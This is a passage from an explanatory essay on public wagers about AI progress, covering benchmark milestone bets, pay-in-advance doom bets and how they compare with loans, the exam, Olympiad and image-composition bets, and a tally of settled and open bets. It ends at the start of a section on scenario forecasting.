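At these odds, a person could offer the 2030 bet while expecting to lose it, and Barnett did. After two people had accepted, he wrote that he thought he had a more than 50 percent chance of losing, but that the bet's expected value was still positive. His probability of winning was therefore between 25 and 50 percent. His offer to bet against short timelines did not mean that he thought two milestones were unlikely by 2030.

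That summer Google's Minerva model scored over 50 percent on MATH, and Barnett lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to about 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities, so by that estimate neither bet now had any expected gain for him.

Two people had accepted the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 deadline.

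### Did the offer contradict the claim?

Several commenters thought that the 2030 bet did not match the original post's forecast. The post gave dangerous AI a probability of about 30 percent, but the bet would appeal only to someone who gave two milestones more than 75 percent. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI 30 percent should give the milestones far more. They also pointed to the even-odds version of the bet for 2026.

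The reply can be checked with a little arithmetic. Assume, in its favour, that dangerous AI would certainly pass at least two milestones on the way. The 30 percent claim then supplies 30 of the 75 percentage points that a taker needs. If *x* is the chance of two milestones by 2030 in a world where AI does not become dangerous, the taker needs

$$0.30 + 0.70x > 0.75$$

which makes *x* at least 64 percent. The same sum for the 2026 bet gives 29 percent, though the true requirement is higher, because in many of the dangerous worlds the milestones might fall only after that deadline. So a person could consistently believe the original claim and refuse both bets. The offer put more pressure on people with short timelines at the 2026 deadline than at the 2030 one, but it never tested the 30 percent directly.

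The choice of milestones weakened the test further. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, had imagined an AI that was superb at software engineering but not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. In that scenario, the author thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely, though the two mathematics milestones were also plausible. Barnett and Besiroglu found it baffling that AGI could be close while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The two sides disagreed about which abilities an AI needs to be dangerous, and a bet on these milestones could not have settled that at any odds.

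Another commenter objected that the return was too low. Even if certain to win, a taker who set aside $3,000 for nearly eight years would gain only $1,000, or about 3.8 percent a year. Invested at 5 percent, the $3,000 would grow to about $4,370. The published terms weaken this objection because they required no deposit. A taker could have kept the money invested and paid only after losing.

### Two concessions

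Barnett later went through the milestones one by one in a retrospective and decided that the bet was bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. The only milestone he defended was the dishwashing robot.

He had relied on other people's claims that MATH was difficult. When he downloaded the problems after Minerva's result, he found many that needed only a formula, and he eventually estimated that these made up about 80 percent of the benchmark. MATH had looked hard because the earlier best score was 6.9 percent, but that score came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. On MMLU, random guessing scores 25 percent, so he now thought a score of 80 percent showed less skill than he had assumed. A commenter disagreed, since ordinary people score about 35 percent and experts about 90. On APPS, a DeepMind paper had shown that incorrect programs could pass the tests. He had probably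 also overestimated the difficulty of an Olympiad gold medal.

Spotting two of the errors required no knowledge of benchmarks. The computing used in training had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would pass his threshold within three and a half more years. He had also meant the Tesla milestone to require roughly human-level driving, but many people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

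Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. One of the takers reported that both had paid. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost. GPT-4, released that week, averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80 percent on all 57 subjects. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought that any win would probably be on a technicality. His concession was therefore another forecast, made before the bet had resolved.

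One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. His median for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. His *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gives the same 2047 median for AI that makes the world economy grow by over 30 percent in a year. He wrote there that using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models would handle long chains of reasoning more easily than he had thought.

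He had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Losing the bet was strong evidence against his judgement of the benchmarks but weaker evidence about the gap, which none of the seven milestones measured directly.

### When winning makes money worthless

A taker of the 2030 bet faced a further problem. They would lose $3,000 in an ordinary world and win $1,000 in a world where AI had advanced quickly, perhaps to the point where $1,000 no longer mattered. If a dollar in the winning world is worth only a fraction *k* of an ordinary dollar, the break-even probability becomes

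$$\frac{a}{a+kb}$$

For the 2030 taker, setting *k* at one half raises the break-even probability from 75 to 86 percent. At *k* = 0 it reaches 100 percent, and no odds would make the bet worth taking.

Kokotajlo described himself as near that extreme. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he gave a 50 percent chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. He wrote that money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth roughly nothing to him.

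The economist Bryan Caplan gets round this by paying first. If the world ends, the pessimist has had the money to spend, and if it doesn't, the pessimist pays back more. Caplan (2017) reports that in January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

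Vasco Grilo copied the design on a larger scale, on terms he describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund for AI safety and other long-term causes but now preferred animal welfare. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

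Colbourn has since made similar agreements with others. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom* (bruce, 2025) describes one in which the forum user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for two later payments, each due only if more than a billion humans are alive at the time. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 on the terms he had agreed with Yudkowsky.

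The implied interest in the table is the yearly rate, above inflation, at which the first payment would have to grow to match the later ones.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Due if people survive, plus inflation | Implied interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | About 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | About 21% |
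| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | At least 19% |

Only the first of bruce's two payments has fallen due so far. The other three bets are still open.

### Why not take out a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. He pointed out that nobody has to repay a mortgage either if the world ends.

To compare the two, suppose the pessimist receives a sum *S* now and owes *R* times that sum after *T* years. A bank would charge interest at a yearly rate *r*, with the principal and interest due together after *T* years.

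| | Now | If the world ends first | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Receive *S* | Pay nothing | Pay *R* × *S* |
| Loan | Receive *S* | Pay nothing | Pay (1 + *r*)^*T* × *S* |

The two rows differ only in the last column, so the loan is cheaper whenever *R* is greater than (1 + *r*)^*T*, whatever the probability of catastrophe. Someone should prefer the cheaper debt whether they are 1 percent or 99 percent sure of doom. Over three years, a bet that doubles the debt costs 26 percent a year, while a loan at 12 percent would multiply the debt by only 1.4.

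Caplan called his own bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, since $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 anyway. For Yudkowsky, the terms were not far from those of an ordinary loan, and he said the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he would exploit this record by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival.

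Real loans are more complicated than the table suggests. Many require monthly payments, so a borrower would have repaid part of the debt before the catastrophe. Banks also limit how much they lend. Grilo argued that a pessimist should borrow from banks until further loans were no cheaper than the available bets, and then use both. That is sound, but it means that when a pessimist who can still get cheaper loans turns down a bet, the refusal is not evidence that they doubt their own forecast.

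A person who cannot borrow may do better with the bet. If money is equally useful to them now and later, they gain when the expected repayment is less than what they receive, or

$$(1-p)R < 1$$

where *p* is now the probability that catastrophe cancels the debt. For a debt that doubles, *p* has to be above 50 percent. Here an accepted bet does carry information about belief, provided the person would otherwise spend the money or leave it idle.

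Colbourn only partly fits this description. When a commenter told him that borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 would be strictly better, he answered that banks refused him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but worried that the rate might rise above 15. At a steady 10 percent, a €10,000 debt would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028, and at 15 percent to about €16,700. Both are less than €20,000 even before adding inflation, though borrowing would have put his collateral at risk.

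His other reasons for offering the bet reveal more than the odds do. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50 percent, which is the break-even figure. He thought money would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than at the end of 2027. He expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, which would make the deal profitable even for someone with no fear of AI. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was.

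The person who pays in advance is in the opposite position to the borrower. If they could otherwise earn a return of *r*, they need a chance of repayment above

$$\frac{(1+r)^T}{R}$$

Grilo used the 5 percent a year that global stocks had returned above inflation since 1900. At that rate, money grows by a factor of 1.20 over 3.67 years, so with the debt doubling, he needed at least a 60 percent chance of repayment to match it. He put the risk of extinction at only one in ten million a year, so he thought the chance of survival was far above 60 percent. He still expected to receive only about 90 percent of the money. Nearly all of the shortfall must come from doubts about payment, because the extinction risk is so small.

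Such doubts are hard to remove. Colbourn offered his house as security, but he had been told that a court would probably not enforce the contract. bruce shared a legal template because doubts about enforceability seemed to be the main thing stopping others from making similar agreements, but admitted that the template guaranteed nothing. A borrower who becomes more certain of doom may also see less reason to save for the repayment, so the belief that the bet is supposed to measure can itself increase the lender's risk.

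Caplan used the loan argument against the pessimists. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 90 percent sure of doom within five years. At 8 percent interest, each dollar borrowed becomes $1.47 of debt, so that person's expected repayment is only about 15 cents. For someone who puts doom at 30 percent, the expected repayment is about $1.03, so they have no reason to borrow heavily, and they would have a 70 percent chance of having to repay the debt.

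### Settling before the end

If a bet paid in advance would mostly reflect interest rates, the bettors can account for interest separately from the odds. One person proposed that Grilo pay $50,000 immediately and receive about $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The payout included interest of 4.5 percent a year and a further multiplier of 1.2 for the odds. Leaving interest aside, for each dollar Grilo paid, the proposer would gain $1 if AI succeeded and lose $0.20 if it failed, so the offer made sense for the proposer if they thought AI's chance of success was above one in six. The milestone was also meant to arrive while people could still influence what happened next. Grilo declined because the sum was a large part of his savings and he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then. He also wanted a higher interest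 rate because he expected a better return from the stock market.

Besiroglu had suggested settling long bets in stages in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022). Two people bet on a distant event and agree to review the bet after a fixed period. At the review, each sends their current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once. If they end the bet there, one pays the other according to how far the average of the two probabilities has moved from the odds they first agreed. Otherwise, the bet continues until the next review. He described reviews every five years, and the April 2022 offer included a version with repeated two-year contracts.

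To stop people from misreporting, the arrangement requires each person to accept further, fairly large bets on either side at the odds they report. Someone who thinks an event is 80 percent likely but reports 95 percent to gain at the review could then have to bet that it will happen at odds they consider bad.

Suppose Ann and Ben each stake $1,000 at even odds, with Ann betting that the event will happen. Two years later, she reports a probability of 70 percent and he reports 50. Their average has risen from 50 percent to 60, which raises the value of Ann's claim on the $2,000 pot from $1,000 to $1,200, so Ben pays her $200. Ann collects the money while it is still useful, which is why this arrangement appeals to someone who expects a catastrophe.

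However, the payment may not reflect anything that happened in those two years. If Ann believed 90 percent from the start, Ben believed 40 and neither changed their mind, the average at the review is 65, and Ann collects $300. The commenter MichaelStJules raised this problem. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the more favourable odds does better in any bet. That is an argument that the payment is fair, but MichaelStJules's point was that outsiders can't tell from the payment which way opinion has moved. Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that two people who each think the other irrational would converge on the truth about something they couldn't yet test. He recommended betting on nearer events that their models predict differently. For AI that is usually the better plan, as long as the nearer events bear on the dispute, and the seven milestones had fallen short of that.

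### What the odds leave out

The best argument for betting is that it makes people do work they would otherwise skip. Barnett and Besiroglu had to specify what counts as cheating on a benchmark, how to price a training run and whom to email if there was a dispute about a robot. Barnett discovered how easy the MATH benchmark was because he had money and reputation at stake. He was shocked to find poor reasoning behind nearly all of his milestones, and he probably would not have examined an essay on long timelines as harshly. But he did most of this checking after making the offer, so the bet improved his later forecasts more than the one he had bet on.

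One reason not to read bets as beliefs is that the same stake matters more to some people than to others. Commenters on the April 2022 offer noted that $1,000 was basically nothing to some people and would have been nearly lifesaving to others. A common model assumes that each doubling of a person's savings matters equally to them. Under this model, someone with $100,000 would risk $3,000 to win $1,000 only if they believed their chance of winning was slightly over 75 percent or higher. Someone with $4,000 would need to believe it was at least 86 percent, because losing would leave them with only $1,000. If both believed the chance was 80 percent, only the wealthier person would take the bet.

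Fear of better-informed takers also distorts the odds people offer. An open offer attracts the people most likely to beat it. Suppose Barnett had given himself a 40 percent chance of winning at the 3:1 odds. If he then learned that the person accepting had studied all the benchmarks, he might reasonably have dropped to 20 percent, below the 25 percent he needed to break even. He later wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen how poor his predictions were. A cautious person asks for better odds to allow for this risk, or makes no offer, and either way looks less confident than they are.

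One reader wondered whether so few takers meant that people on the forum didn't really believe in the short timelines they talked about. Barnett thought it more likely that few had looked closely enough to notice how weak some of the benchmarks were. Some may also have refused because they expected money to be worth little to them if they won. So declining a bet is weak evidence of insincerity, though the evidence is stronger when the sum is small, the deadline is near and the odds are clearly generous.

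People also bet to show others what they believe. The person who took the 2030 offer wrote that his goal was to convince others that he took his beliefs seriously, and that he wasn't worried about the details. Colbourn called signalling his major motivation, and said he would rather have bet against someone hostile to worries about AI than against a member of his own community. A commenter on Grilo's post objected that if people accept losing terms for the publicity, others can no longer infer their beliefs from the terms.

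Barnett worried that people would cite a lost bet as proof that he had been deeply wrong, when he had never been very confident of winning. The odds alone could not show how confident he was, since they were consistent with a 26 percent chance of winning as well as a 99 percent one. His comment that he expected to lose the 2030 bet revealed more about his beliefs than his $500 stake did.

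## Who has won the bets on AI progress so far?

People who expected faster progress have won the settled bets on AI, including against Barnett and Besiroglu. Each of these bets concerned a particular test or task. The bets about general intelligence and the economy are still open.

### Six economics exams

By January 2023 Barnett had also bet against Caplan that AI would progress quickly. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of Caplan's labour economics midterms, and Caplan thought that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of their promises. Caplan (2023) published the terms of the bet in *AI Bet!*.

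By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow one attempt at each, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of them. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an older one.

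OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months later. On the exam where ChatGPT had got a D, it scored 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wondered whether GPT-4 had been trained on the exam from his blog, so in April he gave it a midterm from a course he had never taught before. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

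Caplan did not concede after the first A, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. The rules make that plausible. If the AI has a chance *q* of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, Barnett wins with probability

$$q^6 + 6q^5(1-q)$$

which is 89 percent when *q* is 90 percent. So Caplan's estimate is about right for an AI that gets an A nine times in ten. Barnett was cautious too. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, graded the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet. The choice of examiner matters as well. On questions from Steven Landsburg's economics exams at the University of Rochester, the same model scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

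Barnett and Caplan both expected to lose a bet that spring. Barnett conceded his, while Caplan waited, as his terms allowed. A count of settled bets therefore includes Barnett's bet but not Caplan's, although the sceptic in each was likely to lose.

### 8 percent against 16 percent

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, compared their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records them. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16. They staked credibility instead of money.

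OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. Traders on the Manifold market that tracked the prediction, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over the requirement that the AI be built before the contest, and over whether meeting the prediction "in spirit" was enough. Christiano posted there that he would go by whether a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment on his original post, Christiano confirmed it.

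Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those four years. The 2025 systems solved all but the last of the six problems. Several systems got perfect scores in 2026, but that was a year too late to count, so he seems to have been right on this.

How much should the gold medal raise anyone's trust in Yudkowsky's judgement over Christiano's? The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability that one person gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it:

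$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67 percent to 33. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one, and the observer's confidence in him would have risen only from 50 percent to 52. Christiano expressed the same figures in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, so that Yudkowsky would get one bit if an AI won gold and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit if none did.

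Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability. A commenter who gave 30 percent before the result did better than either, with a probability 1.9 times Yudkowsky's. That is almost as large as the ratio between Yudkowsky's probability and Christiano's.

An observer would need many more questions like this one to tell the two forecasters apart at odds of, say, 20 to 1. If such events happen 16 percent of the time, each question provides an average of 0.05 bits of evidence for the 16 percent forecaster, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 87 questions. If they happen 8 percent of the time, reaching the same odds in favour of the 8 percent forecaster takes about 106. These counts assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI in the same few years are not.

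Even a ratio of two may be too high. One commenter would have updated by only about 5 percent after a gold medal, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, had almost no trend to extrapolate, and thought the question had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether AI progress will be gradual. The two had looked for a better test but found none.

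He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when the prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, it would put it on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix such mistakes within months. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving the problem would take something close to general AI. They bet $100 at even odds.

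Alexander (2022), *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available, and the bettors would give it five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, with a raven perched on a woman's shoulder and holding a key in its mouth. The model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced an image that was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

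The claim in the title of Alexander's post turned out to be wrong, and he withdrew it. He had scored Google's Imagen at three out of five, using robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had his team look at the same pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and that the robot farmer barely looked like a farmer, was not really in a cathedral and held a ball that was more orange than red.

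| Date | Model | Prompts passed, out of 5 | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A reader |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander |

The reader's score comes from the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*. The result in the last row settled the bet. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and that Gwern agreed Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

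In 2022, Alexander wrote that winning the bet had made him more certain that larger models and normal progress could solve even very difficult problems. But he had scored the bet himself, and by the evaluators' later count, only one image, of a cat, supported his conclusion. He still turned out to be right about the direction of progress.

Allowing ten attempts also made the test easier than it sounds. A model that gets a scene right 7 percent of the time has an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries. Alexander later suspected that the earlier models had got some pictures right by coincidence.

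After the bet was settled, Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but disputed that AI had mastered composition, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander himself reported that ChatGPT still failed a longer prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He attributed this to a limit on how much the model could keep track of at once, which he expected better planning to remove. The result mostly shows that the five short prompts Vitor had accepted were a weak test of a much broader ability.

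### Bets still open

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, has a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they list ten tasks. AI would have to:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write accurate obituaries of *New York Times* quality
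- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre discoveries
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 percent chance of success to break even. According to a note added to the post, these odds reflect Brundage's confidence and shouldn't be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charity.

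Three of the ten tasks require work good enough for a major prize, so Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of them even if it manages the other seven. That may explain why 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17 percent chance in January 2025. Brundage's own estimate was 91 percent, which is different enough for the result of this one bet to be useful evidence about whose forecast was better. If AI falls short, the likelihood ratio will favour the Metaculus forecasters by about 9 to 1, and if AI succeeds, it will favour Brundage by over 5 to 1.

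Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. At that point, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not any four of the ten. Two results in Cotra's August review relate to other tasks on the list. The 50-hour Pokémon run was slower than the bet seems to allow and covered only one game. The software-checked proofs settled open questions, but the bet is about translating other people's proofs. A later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

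The judges have broad discretion, and may count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. This stops Marcus from winning merely because no company wanted to build an AI that writes obituaries, but the judges may have to rule on tasks without seeing AI attempt them.

An older bet, still open, is on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one will, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him. The bet uses its own version of the test, so a chatbot that fools people in a casual exchange doesn't settle it. In 2024 Manifold traders put the chance of a pass at 55 percent and Caplan's chance of winning his exam bet at 7 percent, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

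Other open bets concern the economy. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins if world output either quadruples from its 2024 level or falls by half. Quadrupling would take growth of about 7 percent a year for 20 years. Caplan will judge the outcome and has agreed to try to count production that official statistics would miss, such as things that AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes.

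| Fast side against slow side | What the fast side needs | Deadline | Fast side risks | Fast side could win | Break-even probability for the fast side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage against Marcus | 8 of 10 tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Barnett against Caplan | 5 As in 6 exams | January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | 15% growth in a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
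| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output four times as high, or half | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |

Besiroglu bet against fast AI progress in 2022 but has since bet on it too. Taylor's collection includes a 2025 bet between Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt, at 3:1 odds in Besiroglu's favour. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI will write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each.

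### Fast predictions that failed

In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the claim false and mentions no taker. Taelin has since said AGI is more likely than not to come in 2026.

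Taylor evaluated twelve predictions about 2025 and judged that nine of them had overestimated AI. One person thought that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected a new line of research to produce a small, continuously learning model at GPT-4's level within six months. Brundage thought that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year, which Taylor rated "likely false". Of the other three predictions, Marcus's was right, one about training methods was partly right, and Taylor's own had underestimated AI. In 2023 she had doubted that AI would solve a certain kind of word puzzle.

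These results look like the reverse of the betting record, but they come from a different group of claims. Taylor used a convenience sample, and she notes that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The failed predictions also tended to set very short deadlines or claim sweeping effects. A bet needs a second person to agree to the terms, and the two usually settle on something a judge can check.

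### Why the count is lopsided

The count below excludes bets on human extinction. It lists the two people who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer as separate winners, and includes the Olympiad disagreement although no money changed hands. The open bets include Druggan's on mathematical research, a second bet between Caplan and Barnett (on explosive growth), and one on a crash in the AI market.

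| Subject of the bet | Fast side won | Slow side won | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named test, exam or set task | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| General intelligence | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The economy | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Part of the imbalance comes from timing. Someone who bets that AI will do something can win on the day it happens, or earlier if the opponent concedes, while someone who bets against it usually has to wait for the deadline. If 100 ten-year bets will end with 50 wins for each side, and the fast side's wins are spread evenly over the decade, the fast side leads 25 to 0 after five years, with 75 bets still open, even though the two sides are equally good forecasters.

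A fairer count includes only bets whose original deadlines have passed. That excludes Helm-Burger's win, which had a 2030 deadline, and leaves the bets on the Olympiad and the pictures, and Tomás B.'s bet on the milestones. The people betting on fast progress won all three, so timing can't be the whole explanation. But the three bets are closely related. An Olympiad gold medal was one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones, and all three results depended on the same few years of rapid improvement in large AI models.

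The choice of deadline also affects who wins. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave Alexander a 90 percent chance of winning by the end of 2023, but he had not won by then. If the bet had ended at that point, 18 months before its actual deadline, Vitor would have won.

In some bets, it is the sceptic who can win early. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the sceptic wins if there is a crash by the end of 2026, while the person who expects steady progress has to wait until then. The stakes are $5,000 against $25,000.

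This count excludes offers that nobody accepted. If someone had accepted Taelin's, the slow side would have a win on general intelligence. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and a reader objected that his criteria were unclear. Sceptics make offers too. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes the writer Freddie deBoer's offer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, wages, output and inequality.

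How much a win shows also depends on the odds. If MacAskill's side and Karnofsky each had a 25 percent chance of winning, both of their bets would be profitable in expectation, but they would still both lose 56 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent. Two wins for the sceptics would therefore be weak evidence against the probabilities given by those betting on fast progress.

The same caution applies to a sceptic's winning streak. In 2020 Caplan, who had won all 21 of his settled public bets on a wide variety of subjects, argued on Econlib that such a record is almost all signal, though any single bet also contains noise. A commenter on his exam bet criticised relying on base rates, because someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world. With a 95 percent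 chance of winning each bet, that person would have about a one in three chance of winning 21 in a row without knowing anything about the technologies.

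## How is a scenario forecast written, and does writing one improve judgement?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development might go, offered as the author's best guess or as one plausible course. Unlike a bet, which is about one outcome that a judge can check, it tries to describe how an outcome would come about, who would try to prevent it and what would happen afterwards. Most authors start from the present and work forwards, but an author can also start from a claimed end state and work back to today.

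### Forwards, one period at a time

Kokotajlo described the forward method in *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way to 2026. If *y*₁ stands for the events of the first year, *y*₂ for those of the second and so on, the probability of the whole story is

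$$P(y_1) \times P(y_2 \mid y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) \times \dots$$

where each term is the probability of a year's events given everything before them.

Each year in a scenario forecast limits what can happen in the next. In Kokotajlo's scenario, excitement about chatbots builds up in 2022 and 2023, so for 2024 he had to ask what would happen when the products disappointed people. He wrote that the excitement would fade. He argued that most stories are instead written by choosing an ending and then arranging events to reach it.

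The method requires a lot of invention. Kokotajlo admitted that he often found his own next step implausible, couldn't think of a better one, and moved on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story.

The story grew out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small research group. Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) set out the plan beforehand, which was for people to write future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's work, revise and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was that the US government would surely do something at that point in the story. In an interview for Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he recalled that some participants wrote dated timelines while others described a day in somebody's life in 2035. Only the dated timelines can be checked as forecasts.

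### Numbers, games and a second ending

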